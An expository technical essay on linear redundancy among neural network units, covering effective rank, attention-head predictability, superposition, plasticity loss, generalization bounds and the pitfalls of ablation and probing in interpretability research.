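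*Low-Rank Key Value Attention* (2026) seems to contradict the finding of alignment. It reports that the effective rank across heads in a standard model with 2.5 billion parameters is 94% of the maximum, and concludes that the heads are nearly independent. But its measure compares the combined effect of each head's query and key weights, so two heads with different queries can count as independent even if one head's keys predict the other's.

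### Whether the fit extends to new tokens

*Linear Predictability of Attention Heads* describes no held-out split for its regressions. If the 30,000 tokens were independent, overfitting would matter little. The 640 predictors from five heads would explain about 2% of an unrelated vector's variance by chance, and correcting for this would lower the mean R² of 0.76 by about 0.005.

However, the tokens come from only 150 sequences, so they are not independent and the real bias is probably larger. Measuring the real bias would require held-out sequences.

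The compression experiments offer indirect evidence that the relations among keys hold on text other than the text used to fit them. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1 8B, the researchers used regressions to reconstruct half the key heads from the others, then tested the model on GSM8K. Accuracy fell from 75.4% to 74.6% with regressions fitted on GSM8K and to 74.2% with regressions fitted on psychology questions. But an error in the keys doesn't always change an answer, so accuracy is not a substitute for a held-out R².

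### What reconstruction costs

Reconstruction saves memory because a language model normally stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens while it generates text. The researchers stored these vectors for only half the heads and computed the other half from the stored ones. They chose which heads to store so that every reconstructed head depends only on stored ones, which avoids having deleted units that predict each other. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

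| Model | Original accuracy | Half of keys and values reconstructed | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 63.6% | 58.1% | 5.5 |
| Falcon3-10B | 58.5% | 54.0% | 4.5 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 55.7% | 45.8% | 9.9 |

These losses are large for a 50% reduction in stored vectors. The 10-billion-parameter model lost slightly less than the 32-billion-parameter one, so size alone does not predict the loss.

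On six mathematics tests, reconstructing only the keys lowered the average accuracy of the instruction-tuned Llama from 36.8% to 34.8%, while reconstructing only the values lowered it to 32.5%. The paper attributes the difference to the greater overlap among key matrices, but its appendix shows that the ranking depends on the text used to fit the regressions.

| Test | Text used for fitting | Original | Keys only | Values only | Both |
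|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 36.8% | 34.8% | 32.5% | 30.0% |
| Mathematics | Psychology | 36.8% | 33.8% | 31.5% | 27.2% |
| Coding | Coding | 58.4% | 45.7% | 49.4% | 39.6% |
| Coding | Psychology | 58.4% | 46.3% | 35.4% | 12.8% |
| Other subjects | Psychology | 41.7% | 40.0% | 41.2% | 41.4% |
| Other subjects | Mathematics | 41.7% | 40.6% | 37.3% | 36.3% |

The other subjects are computer science, law, health and psychology. When the fitting text came from a different field, reconstructing values always did more damage than reconstructing keys, including in the three combinations left out of the table. When the fields matched, reconstructing values did more damage only in mathematics. The coding test has 164 problems, so the 3.7-point difference in its first row is six problems and could be chance. Still, the pattern suggests that relations among values are more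 specific to the kind of text, and that keys have much of their advantage because their relations transfer better between fields.

*All Routes Lead to Collapse* (2026) cites measurements by Kayyam and colleagues that also complicate the explanation from overlapping weights. The key and value matrices had nearly equal effective ranks, 687 and 702 out of 1,024. The gap would probably be larger if keys generally had much more overlap among heads than values. These figures come from models other than OLMo-2, so they don't rule out a gap in that model.

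How a head uses keys and values may also matter. An error in a key affects the output only through its dot products with queries, so it has no effect in directions that the queries do not use. An error in a value goes directly into the weighted sum.

### Effective rank of feed-forward layers

The most systematic measurements across feed-forward widths come from small models. In *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, Jha and Reagen (2025) trained LLaMA-style networks with base sizes of 70, 130 and 250 million parameters. They varied the feed-forward width from one to eight times the residual stream's width and computed the covariance matrix of the activations after the nonlinearity. The table gives the participation ratio and the entropy-based effective rank, both calculated from the eigenvalues of this matrix, at the smallest and largest widths.

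| Base model | Feed-forward width | Participation ratio | Share of width | Entropy-based effective rank | Share of width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 512 | 11 | 2.1% | 112 | 22% |
| 70M | 4,096 | 46 | 1.1% | 975 | 24% |
| 130M | 768 | 14 | 1.8% | 135 | 18% |
| 130M | 6,144 | 53 | 0.9% | 1,257 | 20% |
| 250M | 768 | 20 | 2.6% | 221 | 29% |
| 250M | 6,144 | 80 | 1.3% | 1,777 | 29% |

Making layers eight times wider multiplied the participation ratio by about 4 and the effective rank by 8 to 9. Jha and Reagen conclude that widening a layer mainly adds directions with little variance, while the number of dominant directions grows slowly.

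The trend between the extremes is noisy. In the 250M network, the participation ratio was 65 at twice the stream width, 29 at four times and 23 at six times, before reaching 80 at eight times. Power-law fits of the ratio against width gave exponents of 0.41 ± 0.67 for this network, 0.60 ± 0.41 for the 130M network and 0.45 ± 0.78 for the 70M network. All three intervals include 1, so no single fit rules out growth in proportion to width.

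*NerVE* (Jha and Reagen, 2026), a second study by the same researchers, found that the participation ratio grew almost in proportion to width when normalization came before each block (Pre-LN), as in the feed-forward equation above. The 2025 networks in the table also used Pre-LN. With normalization after each block (Post-LN), the ratio was a smaller share of width, and that share declined as width increased. The earlier intervals are so wide that the two studies are statistically compatible, but the claim that the number of dominant directions stops growing early is not secure.

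Neither measure gives the number of redundant units. The 130M network had an effective rank of 582 at a width of 3,072. Depending on the shape of the spectrum, a layer with that effective rank could need from about 440 to 2,860 principal components to explain 95% of its variance, so the PCA count of redundant units could range from about 210 to 2,640.

Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) computed Roy and Vetterli's effective rank, which uses singular values, for Gemma and LLaMA models in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*. As a share of layer width, it fell with model size in both families. But they computed it for one batch of text at a time, and the rank cannot exceed the number of tokens in the batch. With 2,000 tokens, for example, the share could reach 50% in a layer of 4,000 units but only 10% in a layer of 20,000. Larger models usually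 have wider layers, so this limit could produce some of the decline.

Szatkowski and colleagues also tested how many activations they could set to zero on each input while keeping 99% of the accuracy. They could zero more of the full feed-forward activations than of the gate activations, although the two had similar effective ranks. A low effective rank therefore does not show how many units can be switched off.

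### Depth, training and collapse

How effective rank varies with depth depends on the model's design and training. In GPT-2 networks without position encoding, Jha and Reagen found that the participation ratio declined in the middle and deeper layers. With rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys according to each token's position, it stayed higher in those layers. In a GPT-2 network with 350 million parameters, training with Muon, a recent optimizer, gave a higher participation ratio in the middle layers and a lower perplexity than training with the widely used AdamW.

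The same experiments confirm that the nonlinearity spreads variance over more directions. The participation ratio was higher after the nonlinearity than before it, by a factor of about 20 to 300 in the first two layers of ReLU networks without normalization. Pre-activations can therefore be far more redundant than the activations the next layer receives.

During GPT-2 training, the participation ratio after the nonlinearity rose as validation loss fell, with correlations of −0.93 or stronger at all but the narrowest width. Loss falls over most of a training run, so any quantity that rises steadily would show a strong negative correlation with it. In the 2025 LLaMA networks, the participation ratio as a share of width peaked early and then declined to a plateau, so feed-forward layers show no consistent trend during training. The predictability of attention heads within a layer, however, rose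 throughout OLMo-2's training.

Very high redundancy can also be a sign that training has failed. In a 250M LLaMA network with Post-LN, Jha and Reagen found that nearly all the variance collapsed into one or two directions when the feed-forward width was 2.67 or 4 times the stream width. Perplexity at these widths was above 1,400, compared with 27 at the narrowest width. Normalizing the feed-forward weights prevented the collapse and reduced perplexity to 25 and 24, respectively.

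### The missing measurement of single units

No published study appears to report the R² for linearly predicting individual feed-forward units in a large language model from all the others. Effective rank is not a substitute for this measurement because it does not identify which units are predictable.

The regression is feasible. Llama-3.1 8B has 14,336 units in each feed-forward layer, so one layer requires inverting a 14,336 × 14,336 covariance matrix, which takes up about 1.6 gigabytes in double precision. But the regression needs far more text than the study of attention heads used. An unrelated unit would have an R² of about 0.48 by chance with 30,000 independent tokens, and about 0.05 with 300,000. The researcher would also have to hold out whole documents. Repeating the regression with random feed-forward weights and the same inputs from the trained model would show how much of the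 redundancy comes from the trained weights.

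## What redundancy means for a network's capacity

On a given dataset, an exactly redundant unit adds nothing to what the next layer can compute, because adjusting the other units' outgoing weights can reproduce its contribution, whatever its own outgoing weights are. A layer of rank r can therefore give the next layer the same range of inputs as r linearly independent units from that layer. Casper and colleagues treat redundant units as limits on complexity because a thinner network could compute the same function on the data.

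### How many random labels a layer can fit

A counting theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 expresses this limit as a number of data points. Suppose each of N inputs has one of two labels, and a linear readout (a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant) has to be positive for one label and negative for the other. The readout has D = r + 1 useful adjustable numbers, namely r multipliers and the constant. If the activations are in general position, which in two dimensions means that no three points lie on a line, the number of labelings that some readout can fit is

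C(N, D) = 2 · Σ_{k=0}^{D−1} binom(N − 1, k),

where binom(N − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from N − 1.

The proof adds one point at a time. Every labeling that a readout can fit on the first N points can be extended with at least one label for the new point. Both labels work if the boundary can pass through the new point without mislabeling any of the others. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one adjustable number, so both labels work for C(N, D − 1) of the labelings, and C(N + 1, D) = C(N, D) + C(N, D − 1).

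For the four corners of a square, r = 2 and D = 3, so a linear readout can fit 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labelings. The two it cannot fit give opposite corners the same label and adjacent corners different labels.

A readout can fit every labeling if N is at most D, and exactly half of them if N = 2D. The share falls quickly as N grows beyond 2D. The table compares two layers of 512 units, one with full rank and one with an exact rank of 65, the number of linear and quadratic directions available from 10 inputs.

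| Data points | Labelings fitted, rank 65 | Labelings fitted, rank 512 |
|---|---|---|
| 66 | 100% | 100% |
| 110 | 98% | 100% |
| 132 | 50% | 100% |
| 160 | 1.3% | 100% |
| 1,026 | Almost 0% | 50% |
| 1,100 | Almost 0% | 1.3% |

The layer of rank 65 can therefore fit arbitrary labels on about 130 points, while the full-rank layer can fit them on about 1,024.

These figures apply only to labels that have no relation to the activations. After complete neural collapse with 10 classes, a layer has nine independent directions, so by Cover's count a readout from it could fit random labels on about 20 points in general position. Yet a readout from the same layer can separate any class from the others on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, because the earlier layers have already grouped the images by class.

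The count also assumes that the layer is fixed. The standard-width AlexNets that memorized random labels have 192 units in their last hidden layer, so a readout from fixed activations could separate only about 386 points. But the networks separated thousands of images in just two of the ten random classes, because training also changed the earlier layers and moved the activations until the random labels were easy to separate. The rank of one layer therefore limits what a new readout can learn from it, but not what the whole network can learn.

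### Variance is not importance

Approximate redundancy is a weaker reason to use a thinner layer than exact redundancy is. An untrained layer of 512 ReLU units with 10 inputs has 96.7% of its variance in 65 directions, but its exact rank is still 512 if the dataset is large enough. In principle, a readout could use the remaining 3.3% of the variance to fit random labels on about 1,024 points.

A small residual can even carry all the information that a task needs. Let s be a signal with variance 1, and let y be a label that is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of s. A layer has two units:

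- u1 = s
- u2 = s + 0.01·y

Each unit predicts the other with an R² of 0.9999. The second principal component explains only 0.0025% of the variance, so PCA counts one unit as redundant at any usual tolerance. But 100·u2 − 100·u1 equals y exactly, so a readout from both units gets every label right.

Deleting u2 and readjusting adds u2's outgoing weight of 100 to u1's outgoing weight of −100, so the output is always zero and the readout can do no better than guessing. The formula for the damage from a deletion predicts this failure. Multiplying the residual variance of 0.0001 by the squared outgoing weight of 10,000 gives an average squared change of 1, which is the entire variance of the output. Measuring the change in the network's output would also reveal the problem, but examining the activations alone would not.

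Using such a small difference requires large weights of opposite sign, which also amplify noise. If each unit has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the readout's accuracy falls from 100% to 76%. Rounding causes a similar problem. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in large models, neighbouring values between 1 and 2 are 0.0078 apart, which is almost as large as the 0.01 difference that encodes the label. The number of directions a network can use in practice therefore depends on its noise and numerical precision as well as its rank.

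More copies of a signal can help recover it if their noise is independent, because averaging reduces that noise. With ten noisy pairs instead of one, accuracy rises to 98.7%, although the extra pairs carry no new signal. Exact copies would not help, because they would share the same noise.

### More features than units

A layer can have no redundant units and still represent more features than it has units, an arrangement called superposition. A feature here is a property of the input, such as whether a text is a question. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, model the activations of d units as

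f = Az,

where z lists the values of m features. The matrix A has one row per unit and one column per feature, and column i is the pattern of activations that feature i contributes.

Superposition concerns the columns of A, which must be linearly dependent if m is greater than d, because at most d vectors with d entries each can be linearly independent. Linear redundancy among units concerns the rows, which can still be independent.

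Suppose two units, whose activations can be negative, represent three features with the columns (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The columns add up to zero, so each is minus the sum of the other two. But if exactly one feature is active at a time and all three are equally common, the two units are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Neither unit is redundant, and the participation ratio is 2.

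The next layer can estimate a feature by multiplying the activations by two thirds of that feature's column and adding up the products. When one feature is active, the result is 2/3 for that feature and −1/3 for each of the others, so the error is 1/3 either way. When two features are active at once, the estimates are 1/3 for each of them and −2/3 for the inactive one, so every error doubles to 2/3. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active on any one input.

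Garg and colleagues ask how many units a layer needs if at most k of its m features are active at once and a linear readout must recover every feature to within ε. They prove that, for a fixed ε, a number of units proportional to k²·log m is enough. Their proof fills A with random entries of +1/√d and −1/√d. With enough units, every pair of columns is so close to perpendicular that each active feature changes the estimate of any other by less than ε/k, which keeps the total error from k active features below ε.

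The table applies the formula in their proof to one million features with values between −1 and 1 and an error below 0.5.

| Features active at once | Units that are enough |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5,526 |
| 10 | 22,105 |
| 20 | 88,420 |

In the middle row, the layer stores 45 times as many features as it has units. If the features vary independently and equally, regressing any unit on all the others gives an R² of only about 2%, so no unit is close to redundant. Squaring the number of features, from a million to a trillion, would only double the number of units required.

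Garg and colleagues also prove that any layer needs at least about (k²/log k)·log(m/k) units, up to a constant that depends on ε. Adding a bias and a nonlinear function to the readout does not lower this requirement much. A decoder that searches for the sparsest set of features consistent with the activations needs only about k·log(m/k) units, but a network's next layer can't run such a search in one step, so the linear limit is the relevant one.

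Redundant units don't help meet this requirement. The proof uses the number of units only as an upper limit on rank, so it still holds if the layer's exact rank replaces its width. A layer of 22,105 units with rank 5,526 has no more capacity for features than a layer of 5,526 independent units.

A low PCA count can also be misleading when redundancy is approximate. Garg and colleagues construct a layer in which all the feature columns share one large component, so any two have a cosine close to 1. The readouts are nearly perpendicular to the shared component, so they can still separate the features. If the shared component has 24 times the squared length of each feature's own part and the features vary independently, about 96% of the layer's variance lies in a single direction. The 5% rule would then count all but one of the units as redundant, even though the next layer could recover every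 feature.

### Effective rank and the ability to learn

Networks that train on a long series of changing tasks sometimes become worse at learning new tasks than a freshly initialized network. Researchers call this loss of plasticity, and many have found that the hidden layers' effective rank falls at the same time.

An early example comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Many such systems train a value network to predict the long-term reward of each action, partly using the network's own earlier predictions as targets, a technique called bootstrapping. *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) defines effective rank as the smallest number of singular values that add up to 99% of the total. In value networks that learned Atari games from fixed datasets, the effective rank of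 the last hidden layer, which had 512 units, often ended up between 20 and 100. Performance generally fell as the rank fell.

Kumar and colleagues tested several possible causes of the decline:

- A dataset four times as large did not prevent it.
- In a small grid world, it occurred even when they reinitialized the network before each round of fitting.
- It disappeared when they trained on the rewards that actually followed each action, without bootstrapping.

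These tests show that bootstrapping is a cause of the low rank, but it could harm performance separately, so they don't establish that low rank causes the poor performance. A penalty on the singular values improved performance on Atari, which is more direct evidence for that link, though the penalty may also change other things, such as the overall size of the activations.

Dohare and colleagues reported a similar pattern outside reinforcement learning in a 2024 *Nature* article. Its earlier version, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), found that effective rank fell and the share of constant units rose as networks lost plasticity. Methods that kept units from dying substantially reduced the loss of plasticity.

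Later work has found the same association in other settings, though only as a correlation. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) reports that in a model learning several Atari games, performance declined along with effective rank, an entropy-based measure calculated from singular values. In *Activation by Interval-wise Dropout* (2025), feature rank declined steadily on three Atari games in a standard network but stayed higher with a modified form of dropout, which also improved performance.

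A possible mechanism is that some redundant units cannot separate again. Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, prove that certain groups of identical units stay identical during training. In the simplest case, two units have the same incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights. They produce the same activations and receive the same error signal, so gradient descent updates them identically. The random choice of training examples does not separate them, because both units always receive the same examples. The incoming weights of dead units are similarly stuck, because their gradients are zero.

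Most linear redundancy is not of this kind. In the relation u3 = u1 + 2·u2, the three units have different weights and generally receive different gradients, so further training can break the relation. Even two units with identical activations can separate if their outgoing weights differ and do not meet the theorem's more general conditions. A network with low rank is therefore not necessarily trapped.

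Joudaki and colleagues tested the theorem by widening trained networks with exact copies of their units and continuing to train them. With ordinary gradient descent or Adam, the copies remained identical. In fully connected networks, the copies began to separate after a single step with added noise of 1% of the gradient's size, and dropout also separated them. A small disturbance also separated the copies in vision transformers, but these networks stayed close to the duplicated state. Since units in a trained network are rarely exact copies of each other, the theorem probably describes an extreme case of a more gradual slowdown.

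They also trained four kinds of image network on a sequence of 40 tasks. As accuracy and effective rank fell, duplicate or dead units became more common, depending on the network. In a separate regression task, switching from gradient descent to continual backpropagation, which reinitializes little-used units, raised the rank and lowered the error. But reinitializing units changes their weights as well as their activations, so this result does not show how much of the improvement came from the higher rank.

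Prakash, He and colleagues (2025) provide a stronger test of cause in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*. They added a reward for high effective rank to the training objective and compared the result with L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights. They used three image-classification sequences and a simulated walking robot whose friction with the ground kept changing.

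| Training method | Kept plasticity in |
|---|---|
| Standard training | None of the four settings |
| Reward for effective rank only | None |
| L2 regularization only | Three |
| Both | All four |

If the rank reward did keep the rank high, its failure when used alone is evidence that low rank is not the only cause of the loss of plasticity. But on Continual ImageNet, L2 regularization alone failed, and adding the rank reward preserved plasticity. Low rank therefore seems to contribute to the loss in at least some settings, though raising the rank is not enough to prevent it.

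Prakash and colleagues attribute the problem to the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly its gradient changes as the weights move. In a simplified network whose ReLU units never switch between on and off, each training step multiplies one component of the error by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the curvature for that component. After 1,000 steps, 0.004% of the component remains if ηλ is 0.01, but 99% remains if ηλ is 0.00001. A network that starts a task with too few directions of high curvature cannot learn it in the available time.

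Low-rank activations reduce the number of curved directions. In a common approximation, that number for one layer's weights is the rank of the activations entering the layer times the rank of the gradients leaving it. If the gradients have rank 10, reducing the activations from rank 512 to rank 65 cuts the number from 5,120 to 650. The gradients can also lose rank while the activations do not, which may be one reason the rank reward alone was not enough. Prakash and colleagues found that curvature collapsed before networks failed to learn, but they describe their causal claim as empirical.

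Another explanation for plasticity loss, which does not involve rank, is that the effective learning rate decays too much. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) reports that preventing this excessive decay reduces plasticity loss. The effective learning rate depends on the size of the weights as well as the chosen step size, because the same step changes a network less if its weights are large. Growing weights could therefore slow learning even in a layer with no redundant units, which would also help to explain why L2 regularization works.

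### Redundancy and the success of wide networks

Wide networks often have far more parameters than training examples, but perform at least as well on new data as narrower ones. Casper and colleagues suggest that redundant and prunable units help explain this. They hypothesise that training favours such units as width increases, so a wide network computes a function that a narrower one could also compute and does not use its extra capacity to overfit.

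The main objection is that redundancy also grew faster than width in the networks that memorized random labels. Casper and colleagues accept that redundancy "does not imply generalization". A narrower network can still be large enough to memorize its training set.

A network doesn't need redundant units to compute a simple function either. Casper and colleagues note that a wide network with no redundant or prunable units can compute the same function as a thin one. Individual weights can also limit a network's complexity, and engineers can often delete many of them without removing whole units.

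The measurements also support the hypothesis only weakly, since random weights can produce similar growth in redundancy and the number of non-redundant units kept rising with width. The hypothesis could explain why extra width does no harm, but not why it often improves accuracy, because a wide network that only reproduced the function of a narrower one would perform equally well. Averaging over units with independent noise better explains the improvement.

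A more limited version of the claim has mathematical support. If a fixed coding scheme can describe a trained network in b bits, then with high probability its error rate on new data exceeds its error rate on N training examples by at most about

√(b·ln 2 / (2N)).

With 50,000 training images, this guarantee is useful only if b is below about 144,000 bits, since an error rate cannot exceed 100%. Suppose a network has one million 8-bit weights, and removing half the units in every layer does not change its outputs. About a quarter of the weights would remain, or 2 million bits, which is about 14 times the limit. Casper and colleagues propose using redundancy to improve guarantees of this kind, but it would have to be combined with much stronger compression.

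The guarantee also correctly excludes networks that reproduce random labels. Recording 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, so a network that reproduces them all cannot, on average, be compressed to fewer bits than that. This is too many for the guarantee to apply, even if the network has many redundant units.

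## What redundancy means for interpreting single units

To work out what a single unit does, interpretability researchers often ablate it by setting its activation to zero, then see how the output changes. If the output hardly changes, the unit is prunable but not necessarily redundant.

### Prunable without being redundant, and the reverse

Casper and colleagues show by construction that the two properties can occur together or separately. Suppose a narrow layer has one unit with activation u and outgoing weight 1. Each row of the table shows a way to add a second unit without changing the output.

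| Construction | Activations | Outgoing weights | Output without first unit | Output without second unit | R² of each unit from the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prunable and redundant | u, u | 1, 0 | 0 | u | 1 |
| Only prunable | u, v (uncorrelated) | 1, 0 | 0 | u | 0 |
| Only redundant | u, u | 5.5, −4.5 | −4.5u | 5.5u | 1 |

In the first two rows, the second unit can be pruned because its outgoing weight is zero. In the last row, as in the earlier pair weighted 10.5 and −9.5, removing either copy changes the output greatly. In general, the two weights are (θ + b)/2 and (θ − b)/2, which add up to the original weight θ. Here θ is 1 and b is 10. A larger b makes each ablation more damaging but does not change the intact network's output.

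Ablation therefore measures how much the network, with its current weights, depends on a unit, while linear analysis measures whether the other units carry the same signal and could replace the unit after the weights are readjusted. In the last row, deleting the second copy and adding its weight to the first gives 5.5 − 4.5 = 1, which restores the output exactly.

Training can produce pairs of nearly identical units. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (2025) describes paths along which the loss falls extremely slowly while two units' incoming weights converge and their outgoing weights grow towards plus and minus infinity. Unlike exact copies, these units still differ slightly, and their large outgoing weights amplify that difference in the network's output.

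For example, let two units compute tanh(1.01x) and tanh(0.99x), with outgoing weights of 50 and −50. If x is a standard normal variable, each unit predicts the other with an R² above 0.999. Their combined output is approximately x times the slope of tanh at x. As x grows from zero, this output rises and then falls back towards zero. No multiple of a single tanh unit does this, so if either unit were deleted, the other could not reproduce the output even with a readjusted outgoing weight.

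### Pitfalls of ablation

Ablating units one at a time can miss units that matter. Suppose a later unit outputs u1 + u2, capped at 1, and u1 and u2 both equal 1. Ablating either one alone leaves the output at 1, while ablating both reduces it to 0. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) discusses this problem as overdetermination, and warns that researchers may have to search over sets of components to find all the causes of a behaviour.

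*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) describes ablations in a small network that classifies digits. Ablating a certain pair of first-layer units had a stronger effect than the two single ablations added together, because no other units were left to represent the necessary features.

Ablating units one at a time and ablating them together can lead to different conclusions. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reviews experiments on units that respond mainly to one class of input. Single ablations suggested that these selective units were no more important than others, while ablating many units together suggested that selectivity was mildly beneficial. The paper attributes the disagreement to redundancy across units.

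The value that replaces the activation matters too. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave the small language model Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. He measured the margin (the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the other) and selected 12 feed-forward units that strongly affected it.

Zeroing the 12 units reduced the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random units had almost no effect. The result held for rephrased and new questions. But when Yavuz instead replaced the 12 units' activations with their values from other capital questions, or with the mean of those values, the margin barely changed.

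The 12 units were nearly constant across the questions, with a typical magnitude of 2.53 and a typical deviation of 0.12. Setting them to zero removed a constant that later layers relied on, much like deleting a bias, and did not show that the units held information about any particular city. Replacing each unit's activation with its mean avoids this mistake because it preserves the constant, as does moving a constant unit's contribution into the next layer's biases.

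### Probe weights are not unique

A probe is a simple model trained to predict a property of the input from a network's activations. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) describes a method that ranks units by the absolute size of their probe weights, on the assumption that units with larger weights contain more relevant information.

This assumption fails when units are linearly dependent. If u3 = u1 + 2·u2 on every input, then u1 + 2·u2 − u3 is always zero, and adding any multiple of it to the probe leaves every prediction unchanged. The weights (w1, w2, w3) and (w1 + t, w2 + 2t, w3 − t) are therefore equally accurate for every number t.

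In the simplest case, two units both equal the signal s that the probe should predict. The probe then predicts s perfectly with any two weights that add up to 1.

| Weight on u1 | Weight on u2 | Sum of squared weights | Sum of absolute weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5.5 | −4.5 | 50.5 | 10 |

A researcher who found the first set of weights might wrongly conclude that only u1 holds the signal, and one who found the second might wrongly conclude that only u2 does.

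A unit can get a large weight without carrying the information being decoded. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) explains this for brain imaging, where an uninformative location can get a large weight because it helps cancel noise. Suppose u1 = y + n and u2 = n, where y is the property of interest and n is unrelated noise. The best probe is u1 − u2, so u2 gets a weight of −1 although it is uncorrelated with y. Conversely, a penalty on the weights can give an informative unit a weight of zero if other units are enough to decode y.

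Attribution methods estimate how much each unit contributes to a network's output, often by multiplying the unit's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. For the two copies with outgoing weights of 5.5 and −4.5, this gives scores of 5.5u and −4.5u. Unlike probe weights, these scores are unique for a given network, because training has fixed the outgoing weights. But a network with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 computes the same function and gives each copy a score of 0.5u. Attribution can also miss both units in an overdetermined case, because the gradient, and therefore both scores, are zero where the later unit's output is capped at 1.

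### A test on hallucination units

Non-unique weights affect published claims about language models. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) re-examined a claim that hallucinations (answers not supported by facts or context) can be detected from a small set of feed-forward units. They trained probes on the contributions of all 348,160 feed-forward units in Gemma 3 4B, using a lasso penalty that left only a few nonzero weights.

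The probes detected hallucinations on three sets of questions. They scored a random hallucinated answer above a random correct one 82% of the time on TriviaQA, 97% on BioASQ and 63% on NQ-Open. Cavus and colleagues then checked whether only the selected units could be used to detect hallucinations.

| Dataset | Units selected | Correlated above 0.7 with an unselected unit | Similarity between selections from resampled data | Also among the top units with a squared-weight penalty |
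|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

The similarity is the number of units that two selections share, divided by the number of distinct units in the two combined. At a similarity of 0.47, two selections of ten units each would share about six. Changing the penalty had a larger effect, replacing at least three quarters of the units on every dataset.

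Cavus and colleagues conclude that the probes are predictive but do not identify a unique set of units. This does not mean that the selected units are linearly redundant, because a correlation of 0.7 with another unit explains only 49% of a unit's variance, and the other unit may be in a different layer.

They also report that the selected units affect the model's answers. Suppressing nine of them lowered accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%. However, suppressing random units from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, a drop more than half as large. The significance test compares the suppressed model with the unmodified one, so it does not show that the selected units matter more than random ones.

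### Remedies for dependent units

One remedy is to group dependent units and report one result for the whole group. For the two identical units, the weights add up to 1 in every row of the table, so the group's total weight is well defined even though the individual weights are not. The same is true of the attribution scores 5.5u and −4.5u, which add up to u. A researcher can also ablate all the units in the group together.

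Adding up weights works for copies, but not for every linear relation. For u3 = u1 + 2·u2, changing t changes the total of the three weights. Reporting the covariance between each unit and the probe's output works more generally. Equivalent probes have the same output on every input, up to a constant, so these covariances are the same for all of them. In the noise-cancelling example, the covariance is positive for u1 and zero for u2, which correctly shows that only u1 varies with y.

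The researcher can also report a subspace, meaning all the signals that weighted sums of a group of units can produce. In the three-unit relation, any two units span the same subspace as all three, so a claim that this subspace contains the information does not depend on which two the researcher keeps.

Penalized regression can make the weights unique by penalizing some equally accurate probes more than others. A ridge penalty gives identical units equal weights because equal weights have the smallest sum of squares. The lasso penalty is the same for the first three rows of the table, since the absolute weights in each row add up to 1, so it does not distinguish between them. The elastic net combines the two penalties, and it also gives identical units equal weights while still setting many other weights to zero. But, as with the regressions on single units, a penalty does not identify a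 correct set of weights.

*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* proposes ranking units without probes, using activation statistics to find those sensitive to a property. Scoring units separately gives identical copies the same score. However, it would miss u2 in the noise-cancelling example, and the ten top-ranked units could all be copies of one signal.

### Can a redundant unit have a clear meaning?

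Suppose one unit's activation equals the number of cats in an image, another's equals the number of dogs, and a third's equals the total of the two. Each unit has a clear meaning, and each is exactly redundant given the other two. A redundant unit can therefore still be meaningful, but it isn't the only place where the layer holds its information.

Conversely, a unit that isn't redundant need not stand for a single feature. This is true of both units in the earlier example of superposition.

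*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) gives an example of units that are readable but not individually necessary. One unit in its language model distinguishes function words, such as "the", from content words. Ablating the unit's output changed next-token predictions by less than 0.001 nats, which are often used to measure a language model's loss. The paper explains that training spreads each feature over many units, so this unit's activity is reliable evidence that the feature is present, but other units carry the feature too.

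### Directions or units

This kind of result is the main argument for studying directions, which are weighted combinations of units. The next layer receives only weighted sums, so a feature does not need a unit of its own. Removing a direction also removes the feature from every unit that carries it. In the same experiments, removing the direction for function and content words from the first layer's output harmed performance 148 times as much as removing a random direction of equal norm. For a direction that marks sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228.

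Probe weights are still not unique when they are treated as directions. For two identical units, the weights (0.5, 0.5) and (5.5, −4.5) give the same predictions but point in almost perpendicular directions, with a cosine of 0.10. The direction in which the activations vary, (1, 1), is unique. A researcher who reports a direction should therefore state whether it describes how the activations vary or the weights a probe applies to them.

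The argument for interpreting single units starts from the nonlinearity, which acts on each unit separately. This distinguishes units from arbitrary directions and may encourage features to line up with them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether small sets of units can account for a language model's behaviour. It compared units with the features of sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few learned features.

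Their main task was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, for example choosing "are" after "The parents". They selected a circuit, here a set of units, and tested it in two ways:

- To measure faithfulness, they replaced everything outside the circuit with its mean activation. A faithful circuit preserves the model's preference for the correct verb.
- To measure completeness, they replaced the circuit itself with its mean activations. If the circuit is complete, the preference disappears.

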